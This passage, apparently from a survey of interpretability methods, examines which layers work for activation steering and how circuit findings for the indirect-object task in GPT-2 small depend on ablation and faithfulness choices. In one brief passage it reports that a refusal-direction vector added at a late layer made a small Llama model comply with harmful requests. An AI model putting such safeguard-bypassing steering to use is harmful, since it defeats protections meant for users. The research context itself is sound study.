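The usual explanation sets a lower and an upper limit on which layers work for steering. The lower limit is the layer at which the model first represents the concept, because researchers can't find a useful direction for it before then. To find this point, Panickssery and colleagues projected the activations from their question pairs onto two dimensions. In early layers, the points grouped only by whether the answer was A or B. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, they suddenly began to group by behaviour at layer 10. For the other behaviours, this also happened about a third of the way through the layers.

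The vector can't be added at too late a layer, because the model needs enough remaining layers to turn it into suitable words. A model that is about to output a particular token has little opportunity to reorganise its whole answer. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) describes the best place to intervene as one where the model has computed the concept but has not yet selected specific words.

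This reasoning is plausible, but it only predicts a range, from about a third of the way up to somewhere before the output. It gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6. The upper limit also depends on what the researcher wants to change. Making an answer more cautious or more flattering requires changing many of its words. Changing "London" to "Paris" may only require raising the score of one token, which a vector can do in the last few layers.

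### Facts that respond only to late steering

Billa tested changes of the second sort, using a measure based on the logit lens. The logit lens takes the activation at an intermediate layer and treats it as if it came from the last one. It applies the final normalisation step and the unembedding matrix, then looks at which token gets the highest score. If the prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and the top token at layer 20 is "France", the model's own output step can already read the answer there. Billa's measure is the share of prompts for which this happens:

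$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{i : \arg\max_{t}\,\big[W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h_\ell^{(i)}\big)\big]_t = t_i\Big\}.$$

Here, # is the number of prompts that meet the condition, W_U is the unembedding matrix, LN is the final normalisation, and tᵢ is the correct next token for prompt i. This requires no training.

Most of the experiments use Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, on five types of prompt: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as days of the week, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. For each type, Billa picked one answer, such as "November" for sequences. The steering vector was the difference in mean activation between prompts with that answer and the rest. Billa added it to the activations for prompts with a different answer and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

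| Type of prompt | Layer with the highest logit-lens score | Score there | Rise in probability there | Rise at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 24 | 0.71 | 0.157 | 0.000 |
| Word changes | 24 | 0.51 | 0.386 | 0.000 |
| Analogies | 24 | 0.45 | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 0.69 | 0.239 | 0.006 |
| Geography | 25 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Steering at layer 13, the exact middle, did almost nothing. For four of the five types, steering worked at the layer with the highest logit-lens score. The exception was geography, which scored highest at the last layer, where steering also failed. Steering geography worked best at layer 22.

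Billa also had the model write full continuations. Adding a vector pointing from London towards Paris at layer 22 made Gemma-2-2B place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while adding it at layer 13 left the continuation unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering likewise worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

The logit-lens score predicted the steering effect well across layers. For the five types of prompt in Gemma-2-2B, Billa reports Spearman correlations between the two of 0.72 to 0.87, where 1 means that both measures rank the layers identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Some of this correlation arises because both measures rise towards the end of the network. After Billa controlled for the layer's position, the correlation over all five types fell to 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically significant.

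Billa also built 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe/Asia and metal/wood, to test whether the score predicts which concepts respond to steering at all. Billa could test 23 or 24 of the sets in each of five models. Across these sets, each model's correlation between a concept's highest score at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Part of that correlation comes from concepts that were near zero on both measures. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

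A simpler rule, always steering at the second-to-last layer, would have done nearly as well. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-2B, Billa found that this rule achieved between 79% and 100% of the best layer's effect, depending on the type of prompt. So for this task a late default works, and most of the benefit of choosing a layer with the logit lens comes from moving away from the middle.

This is probably because Billa measures success by the probability of a single token. Near the output, adding a steering vector roughly adds the vector's own token scores to the scores the model would have given anyway. A vector that points towards "Paris" in the unembedding therefore directly raises the score for "Paris". Billa found that the strength of this direct effect also predicted steering success, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.84 in three models.

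Billa's explanation for the failure at the middle layers is that the model already represents the facts there, but in a form its output step cannot decode. A small neural network trained to correct the activations could recover the answers for sequences, geography and arithmetic before layer 13. For word changes and analogies, it could not recover the answers for even half of the prompts until layers 19 and 20, later than the logit lens first detected them. In those two cases, the model may not have computed the answer by the middle layers.

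This result is consistent with the research on editing facts, where early-to-middle layers work better than late ones. Methods like ROME change what the model retrieves when it processes the subject, and the later layers have to carry that information to the answer, whereas Billa's vectors bypass the retrieval.

Refusal behaved differently. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, a refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.8% accuracy at the middle layer. Steering had a strong effect from layer 8 to the end and almost none in the first few layers. Billa's examples of full answers compare layer 0, where the model still refused, with layer 13, where it complied. They don't include the middle layer, so they don't show whether steering there produces better or worse answers than steering at a late layer.

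### One style of explanation in 14 models

Billa's evidence concerns short factual answers. Xu steered how a model explains things, which involves a whole response. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for prompts asking for an explanation by analogy and those for prompts asking for a literal one, taken at the last token of the prompt. A larger model scored each response from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency and whether it answered the question. Xu combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low.

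Xu ran a full layer sweep on seven pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-trained ("instruct") version. The table converts the best layers to relative depth.

| Model (number of layers) | Base: best layer | Relative depth | Score | Instruct: best layer | Relative depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | 2 | 0.08 | 1.38 | 9 | 0.35 | 3.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42) | 5 | 0.12 | 1.36 | 18 | 0.43 | 3.90 |
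| Gemma-2-27B (46) | 0 | 0.00 | 1.88 | 16 | 0.35 | 3.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 15 | 0.47 | 2.35 | 11 | 0.34 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (28) | 18 | 0.64 | 2.57 | 18 | 0.64 | 3.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B (48) | 29 | 0.60 | 3.05 | 24 | 0.50 | 3.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B (64) | 45 | 0.70 | 2.67 | 25 | 0.39 | 3.20 |

The "best" layers for the base Gemma models are weak evidence here, because steering made little difference to those models at any layer.

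The instruct models are more informative. Their best layers lie at fractional depths between 0.34 and 0.64, with a median of 0.39, close to what Panickssery and colleagues found in Llama 2. This reasonably supports starting a search around 0.4 when steering a broad behaviour, but it is weaker support for using 0.4 without searching further. A rule of 0.4 would give layer 11 in Qwen-2.5-7B, seven layers before the best one. Exact half depth is right for one of the seven models and off by three to seven layers for the others. The table can't show how much a miss of that size reduces quality, which depends on how steeply the scores fall on either side of the peak.

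Further training can also move the best layer. The base and instruct versions of Qwen-2.5-32B have the same architecture, but their best layers are 20 apart. At least in this case, a layer chosen for the base model is a poor guide for the instruct version.

Xu tried to find the best layer without a sweep by checking where the analogy vector stops changing direction from one layer to the next. Xu writes that the best layers consistently fall near this point, but the published numbers don't support this very well. In the instruct models, the best layer came between 6 and 21 layers before the vector settled. Xu used the sweep for all the reported results.

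Xu and Billa both ran experiments on Gemma-2-2B. Xu's best layer for analogies was 9, and Billa's best layers for facts were 22 to 24. The middle layer, 13, wasn't the best for either task. The comparison isn't exact, because Xu used the instruct version and scored full responses, while Billa used the base model and measured the next token. Still, a single default seems unlikely to suit both tasks.

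### Picking three candidates instead of sweeping

The main cost of a sweep is running the model and scoring what it writes. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried to avoid most of that by ranking layers with the activations that a researcher already has from building the steering vector. At each layer, they placed every training example on the line that joins the averages of the two classes, so that each example became a single number. Then they calculated

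$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two classes and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

They tested this on five behaviours from Panickssery's datasets in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. A full search covered 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 settings. Searching only the three layers with the highest d′ reduced this to 15. They chose settings on one set of examples and reported results on another.

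With multiple-choice questions, the three candidates gave a median of 97% of the full search's improvement, and the top candidate alone gave 83%. Some results were poor, however. In Gemma, steering raised the share of answers showing hallucination from 32% to 96% at the best layer but only to 76% at the best of the three candidates. In Llama, the candidates for sycophancy lowered the score from 86% to 82%, whereas the best layer raised it to 88%.

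Hundia and colleagues then tested open-ended answers, which another model scored. They prompted each model to write one response showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. A long response has no single answer letter to take an activation from, so they compared three ways of extracting one.

| Type of answer | Activations used for the vector | Top layer by d′ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
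| Multiple-choice | The answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended | Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended | Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended | Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The percentages are again median shares of the best layer's improvement. Three candidate layers were enough in most cases, but the reliability of the single top-ranked layer depended heavily on which tokens went into the vector. With the last token before the response, for example, Llama's hallucination score reached 0.97 at the best layer, 0.60 at the best of the three candidates and 0.44 at the top-ranked one.

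Narrowing the search reduces the work more for open-ended answers, because each setting requires generating and judging new text. With 32 validation prompts, the full search requires 3,520 responses for one behaviour in one model, while testing three candidates requires 480.

A related shortcut didn't carry over from multiple-choice to open-ended answers. Hundia and colleagues tested whether an output's position on the same line shows if steering worked on that example. In the multiple-choice tests, it almost always did for three behaviours, but it was close to chance for survival instinct and sycophancy, which had low d′. With open-ended answers, the results varied widely between behaviours, models and types of vector.

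Billa trained logistic-regression probes on the factual prompts, and they were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering did nothing. This finding may not contradict the success of d′, because the two measures differ. Accuracy barely distinguishes between layers when it is near its maximum at all of them, whereas d′ keeps rising as the classes move further apart. The probes could also use any direction that separated the classes, while d′ measures separation only along the direction that the researcher will add. Neither study tested the other's measure on its own task, so d′ might fail on facts too.

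### The layers outside the search

Hundia and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 31. They explain in a footnote that they used this range for consistency, because earlier and later layers had responded relatively weakly in previous work, citing Arditi and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. Limiting the search is a sensible way to save compute, but the "best layer" in their results is the best of these 22 and may not be the best in the model.

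The same layer numbers fall at different relative depths in models with different numbers of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 10 to 31 run from a relative depth of 0.31 to the end. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, they run from 0.24 to 0.74 and leave out ten layers at each end. The ten left out at the top are in the part of the network where Billa found that factual steering begins to work.

Suppose steering at the best layer in the range improves a score by 40 points, and the best of the three candidates improves it by 39. The candidates then recover 97.5% of the gain available in that range. If an untested layer outside the range would have improved the score by 50 points, they recover only 78% of the gain. Nothing in the study suggests that such a layer exists for these five behaviours, and the sweeps by Panickssery and Xu make it fairly unlikely in the cases they cover. But the study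 can't count as further evidence that the outer layers are worse, because it excluded them on the assumption that they are.

A default can harden without anyone ignoring the evidence. One group sweeps every layer of two models and finds a peak. The next group searches only around such peaks, so all of its best layers fall within that range. A third group could then cite both papers for the same range, although only the first group tested layers outside it.

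The study also doesn't show how much better d′ is than the middle-layer convention. Hundia and colleagues compared the top candidate, the top three and the full search, but didn't compare them with a fixed layer at 0.4 or 0.5, or with three evenly spaced layers. If many layers in the range work about equally well, a cruder rule might achieve most of the gain too. Testing the outer layers and one or two fixed rules on a single behaviour would answer both questions with modest compute.

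### A different layer for each input

All of these methods look for one layer per behaviour, which could be the wrong goal if different prompts respond best at different layers. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives the example of steering a model towards positive sentiment. This may involve ideas about acting in a film review and about flavour in a restaurant review, and the model may represent those ideas at different layers.

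They tested 13 behaviours with 1,000 multiple-choice questions each, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded

$$m = \log p(\text{answer with the behaviour}) - \log p(\text{other answer}).$$

The question's "steerability" is the slope of the line that best fits m against the strength. A steep positive slope means that increasing the strength reliably pushes the model towards the behaviour.

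Gadgil and colleagues found the single layer with the highest average steerability for each behaviour, then the best layer for each question separately. The two differed by an average of 3.8 layers in the 32-layer Llama model (12% of its depth) and 6.5 layers in the 40-layer Qwen model (16%). Some questions responded best in early layers and others in late ones. Using each question's own best layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

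Those gains are an upper bound, because the researchers picked the best layer for each question after trying them all. For practical use, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt. They report that it consistently outperformed a fixed layer chosen by a full sweep, including on inputs that differed from its training data. A layer chosen that way is a stronger baseline than an untested middle layer.

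Gadgil and colleagues describe an earlier method, LayerNavigator, which uses a set of metrics to choose several layers to steer together and keeps those layers the same for every prompt. They focused on single layers partly because steering several at once raises further questions, such as how many to use and how the interventions affect one another.

Predicting a layer for each prompt adds less than a second per example when the model is running. Preparing the training data takes more work, because researchers have to try every layer on every training question. Gadgil and colleagues point out that choosing the best fixed layer properly requires the same sweep. Their method therefore takes no less work to set up than the search that the middle-layer convention lets people skip, but researchers who have already done that search can get more benefit from it by predicting a layer for each prompt.

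## The indirect object task, GPT-2 small and the choice of ablation

Changing an experiment's task takes more work than changing the layer, because it requires new prompts, a new score and new results to compare with. Circuit researchers have often stayed with one task, indirect object identification (IOI), and one model, GPT-2 small. This pair comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), and Mahale's experiment on circuit-finding methods, described earlier, also used it.

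### The task and its circuit

An IOI prompt names two people, repeats one of them and stops where the other name should come next, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 such templates and filled them at random from lists of common first names, places and objects. Every listed word is a single token for GPT-2, so prompts from the same template line up position by position.

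Each template comes in two name orders. If A is the indirect object and B is the subject, the example above is ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). Swapping the first two names gives a BABA prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mixing the two orders stops a model from succeeding by always copying the first name or always copying the second.

The usual score is the logit difference,

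$$\text{logit}(\text{indirect object}) - \text{logit}(\text{subject}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers the right name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher on 99.3% of prompts. Its average probability for that name was only 49%, since the sentence could also continue with a word like "the" or "her".

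Wang and colleagues chose the task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. To see how GPT-2 small does the task, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. This method replaces a head's output with its value from another prompt, but only along chosen routes to later components. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

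| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that the subject has occurred before |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
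| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when someone removes the name movers |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the names they attend to |

The circuit includes no MLPs because Wang and colleagues left them all active. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later MLPs together destroyed the behaviour.

With the other heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. Wang and colleagues also published results that count against their circuit. A simpler version without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, within 0.1, so faithfulness couldn't show which version described the model better. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit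 difference.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose the wrong one more often. In one such prompt, John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. On such prompts, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

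### Why researchers kept using it

IOI is convenient because its single-token answers need no human judge, GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, and Wang and colleagues released their code. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) give similar reasons for choosing the task, and add that they could compare their findings with existing work on its circuit. Beginners also meet the task early, through the ARENA tutorials.

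The choice of model and the choice of task also reinforce each other. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark for interpretability methods and tested four models on its four tasks. GPT-2 small answered 92% of the IOI prompts correctly, but at most 10% on any of the other tasks, which cover arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A researcher who starts from GPT-2 small therefore has few tasks to pick from. Software also limits the choice of model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiments in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* on GPT-2 because it was the only model that all the earlier circuit-finding methods supported. David, writing about keyboards and typists, called this kind of fit between parts technical interrelatedness.

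Mueller and colleagues included IOI because it was so widely studied, and two other tasks because hardly anyone had studied them. They warn in a footnote that working on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning that methods improve on the test without improving in general.

Researchers have meanwhile come to treat the circuit as a correct answer against which to test other methods. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a method that avoids the paired prompts of activation patching, on the grounds that the choice of pairs influences which circuit is found. As one check on the method, they look at whether the heads it ranks highest in GPT-2 small are in Wang's circuit. The top ten are, but Wang and colleagues found those heads by patching between paired prompts.

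### What an ablation removes

To test a circuit, a researcher has to switch off the rest of the model. The three usual methods replace a component's output with zeros (zero ablation), with its average over a set of reference prompts (mean ablation), or with its value from one other prompt (resample ablation). Other options are optimal ablation, which learns the constant that does the least damage, and the Gaussian noise used in causal tracing. Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results. Later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They took means over "ABC" prompts, which use the same templates with three different names. These means keep the grammar of the sentence and the fact that a name comes next, but lose the information about which name occurred twice.

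A toy model shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the next word can only be "Mary", "John" or "the", and "the" always has a logit of 3. One component, N, adds 4 to the logit of each name on every prompt, because a name fits at the end of the sentence. A second component adds 2 to whichever name occurred only once. The table shows the results of ablating N on the Mary and John prompt.

| N's output | Mary | John | "the" | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference |
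|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 4 | 3 | 84% | 2 |
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 3 | 26% | 2 |
| Mean over other prompts | 6 | 4 | 3 | 84% | 2 |
| Value from another prompt | 6 | 4 | 3 | 84% | 2 |

N looks essential under zero ablation, since without it "the" becomes the most likely word, but dispensable under mean or resample ablation, because its replacement equals its normal output. The methods disagree because zero ablation tests everything needed to produce "Mary", including the decision to output a name, while the other two hold that decision fixed. As the last column shows, a researcher who scored the experiment by logit difference would call N dispensable under all three methods.

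Mean and resample ablation can also disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry one signal about where the subject first appeared and a weaker one about which name it is. The logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where p (position) and t (name) are 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one. If a researcher averages the position signal over both name orders and the two values cancel, p is 0 and the formula gives 0.99, so the model should still prefer the right name. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the opposite order, p is −1 and the formula gives −1.32, so the wrong name wins. (Wang and colleagues measured −0.99 in that case.)

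### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then retested Wang's circuit, varying one choice at a time.

One of these choices was whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, whereas ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. Wang's circuit specifies which heads pass information to which, so it is natural to ablate edges, but the original test ablated nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, keeping the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did.

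The score was also lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges. Ablating every token position lowered the score, and averaging over more ABC prompts raised it. Scores were higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so faithfulness is 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score on their data too. Averaging also hides a large spread. On some individual prompts, Miller and colleagues measured a faithfulness of tens of thousands of percent, which happens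 when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

Later work has standardised some of this. MIB defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where m is a logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than having no circuit at all, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten circuit sizes and summarise the curve in two ways, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. The area under the curve rewards circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1 rewards circuits that match the model, including the components that hold it back. The negative name movers would count against a circuit on the first measure and in its favour on the second.

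A circuit's score depends on the ablation method even when papers share a formula. Using the same kind of normalisation, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored Wang's circuit at 0.96 with mean ablation, 0.91 with optimal ablation and 0.64 with resample ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which gave the highest score of the three.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, as in the toy example, and show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. They don't conclude that one ablation is correct. One connection in the transformer carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out.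 An earlier study had marked down three circuit-finding algorithms for missing such connections, but its answer key assumed zero ablation while the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key that matched the algorithms' ablation, and adapted two of the algorithms to remove connections as the third already did, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

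This makes the choice of ablation less arbitrary than it looks, provided that researchers say which question they are asking. MIB fixes the replacement prompt for every example. That turns a default into a standard, in the sense used earlier, but it also favors methods that use the same kind of replacement. For one popular method on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the gap to the full model was 0.03 when the search used MIB's replacement prompts and 0.29 when it used means.

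### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A faithful circuit might still be a poor description of how a model performs a task, because the important components could change from prompt to prompt or be ones that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both possibilities in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks, including IOI, and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They defined each prompt's circuit as the highest-scoring 10% of attention heads and MLPs, and a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

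These circuits were consistent across prompts. With the better-known of two search methods, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. With the first method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the second method, the gap was 5.4 points.

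When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the pattern reversed. Performance on each task fell most when they ablated that task's own circuit, but the circuit covered only about 4% of a typical prompt's neurons. They mainly used zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, so the choice of ablation probably doesn't explain the reversal.

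Much of the overlap between tasks was whole MLPs, which made up more than 90% of the circuits the first search method found in the Gemma models. Wang's circuit avoids that problem only because Wang's search excluded MLPs. Li and Subramani didn't test GPT-2 small, so they don't show whether Wang's 26 heads are specific to IOI.

### Different circuits for ABBA and BABA

Wang and colleagues describe one circuit for all their prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model got right, then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by template wording instead.

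The two GPT-2 groups share many components, including one of Wang's name movers, head 9 in layer 9, but this head receives different information in each group. In BABA prompts the right name comes second, and earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". In ABBA prompts the right name comes first, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues treat these labels as suggestive because a language model wrote them, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.

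Chen and colleagues argue that a task has no single circuit. They searched for small sets of connections that still let the model choose the right name when all others are set to zero, with a penalty for reusing connections already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

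Twenty such searches had 11 connections in common. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share none, so the 11 look like a real core, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap negligible. With only these 11 connections, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and with only three of them it did so 86.7% of the time. Those three run from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10 and on to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a negative name mover. With nothing to direct its attention, such a head would lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once, which is probably why three connections are enough to get most answers right.

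When Chen and colleagues removed the three connections from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. They then ran new searches that couldn't use these connections. On the mixed prompts, the searches found no circuits with more than 80% accuracy, but on ABBA or BABA prompts alone they still found small circuits that worked. Chen and colleagues conclude that no component is indispensable. But the circuits that handle only one order could instead be copying by position, because the right name always comes first on ABBA prompts and second on BABA prompts. Wang's design mixes the orders to block that shortcut. The result fits the separate groups that Franco and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence that the full task has no core.

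The test also makes it easy to find many circuits, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues used a method called Edge Pruning to compare circuits found with that goal and circuits found by matching the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. The least similar pair had an overlap of 0.06 under the first goal and 0.34 under the second, so some of the variety comes from the test being too lenient.

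The choice of ablation also affects these searches. At the same threshold, a search method called ACDC kept an average of 353 connections when it ablated with values from another prompt and 2,195 when it ablated with zeros.

### Errors and known mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small made 884 mistakes on 100,000 IOI prompts when it only had to choose between the two names. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model on more than 99% of the prompts, so high average agreement is almost no evidence that the circuit explains the mistakes.

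Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the prompts the model got right separately from those it got wrong. Under mean ablation, Wang's circuit and three circuits found by algorithms matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Wang's circuit matched 15.2% of the errors. Under resample ablation, it matched 40.6% of them, but its agreement on correct choices fell to 91.2%.

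Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and token position to Wang's circuit. On new prompts, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The object being given, which the templates treat as filler, sometimes determines the model's answer. Some of the added heads carry information about the object, and when the researchers replaced that information with its value for "snack", the circuit gave the right name again on 107 of the 137 errors that the added heads had enabled it to reproduce.

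Researchers who use any of these scores assume that a more faithful circuit is better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by making edited versions of known circuits, all the same size, and comparing them in pairs. They checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. The table shows how often the lower-scoring circuit agreed more.

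| Task or model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Comparing years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten models with known mechanisms | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

The figures for resample ablation are low partly because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure agreement on the new prompts. The other two columns are still informative. On IOI, choosing by mean ablation gave the worse circuit in about a quarter of the pairs.

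The ten models in the last row come from InterpBench, a collection of small networks trained to implement known circuits. In one of them, zero ablation misranked 72% of the pairs that included the known circuit. On average, the circuits it wrongly ranked higher agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than those it ranked lower. Geng and colleagues attribute such failures to the altered inputs a circuit receives when the rest of the model is ablated. Restoring some of the normal inputs reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings they selected for this test.

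Mueller and colleagues ran a related check, using a model they had trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. In GPT-2 small, measuring the effect of every connection exactly, instead of approximating it, gave the best circuits. On the model with the known circuit, the same method scored 0.28 at telling the true connections from the rest, which was the lowest score of the methods they tested and below the 0.44 of a random ranking. The method was slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the low score.

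### Can GPT-2 small do the task?

Recent papers disagree even about how often GPT-2 small gets IOI right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report about 80%. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* gives 13% and concludes that the model doesn't solve the task. Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as correct.

| Study | Prompts | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
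| Wang and colleagues | 15 templates | Right name ranks above the subject | 99.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15 templates | Right name ranks above the subject | 99.1% |
| Mueller and colleagues | MIB's public test set | Model writes the right name | 92% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 4 templates | First word the model writes is the right name | 79.7% |
| *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* | 1 template | Right name is the most likely of all tokens | 13% |
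| *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* | 1 template | Right name ranks above the subject | 57% |

The measures in the first two rows take only the two names into account. In the next three, the model also fails if it prefers "the" or "her", even when it has identified the right person. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things.

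The choice of objects explains most of the gap between 80% and 92%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 300 prompts with eight objects, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mention "the keys". Without those 45, it got 236 of 255 right, or 92.5%. In four other random samples of prompts, it still failed on at least 75% of those with "the keys". Their score doesn't distinguish failures where the model chose the subject from those where it wrote some other word. To look for the cause, they used one of Bloom's SAEs and found a feature for cryptographic keys that was active almost only on the keys prompts. Removing it didn't help, and accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

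The 57% is harder to explain, because it uses the same comparison as the 99.3%, and guessing would give 50%. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* chose words that are single tokens for the three larger models it studies, whose tokenizers differ from GPT-2's. If GPT-2 splits some of the names, the score would be based on fragments, but that is only a guess. The two studies with 100,000 prompts each are better evidence, and both found that GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name. It is much less reliable at writing that name unprompted. A report of a circuit for "IOI in GPT-2 small" needs to say which of these behaviours the circuit is supposed to explain.

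### What a shared test can and can't show

The best argument for keeping IOI comes from the research that criticises it. Miller, Franco, Zhang, Geng and their colleagues could find the weak points of Wang's circuit because Wang and colleagues had published it in enough detail to retest. Keeping the task fixed also made the effect of the ablation method easier to see, as any shared setting would. The test also takes little compute, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi collected all their activations in about ten minutes on a laptop.

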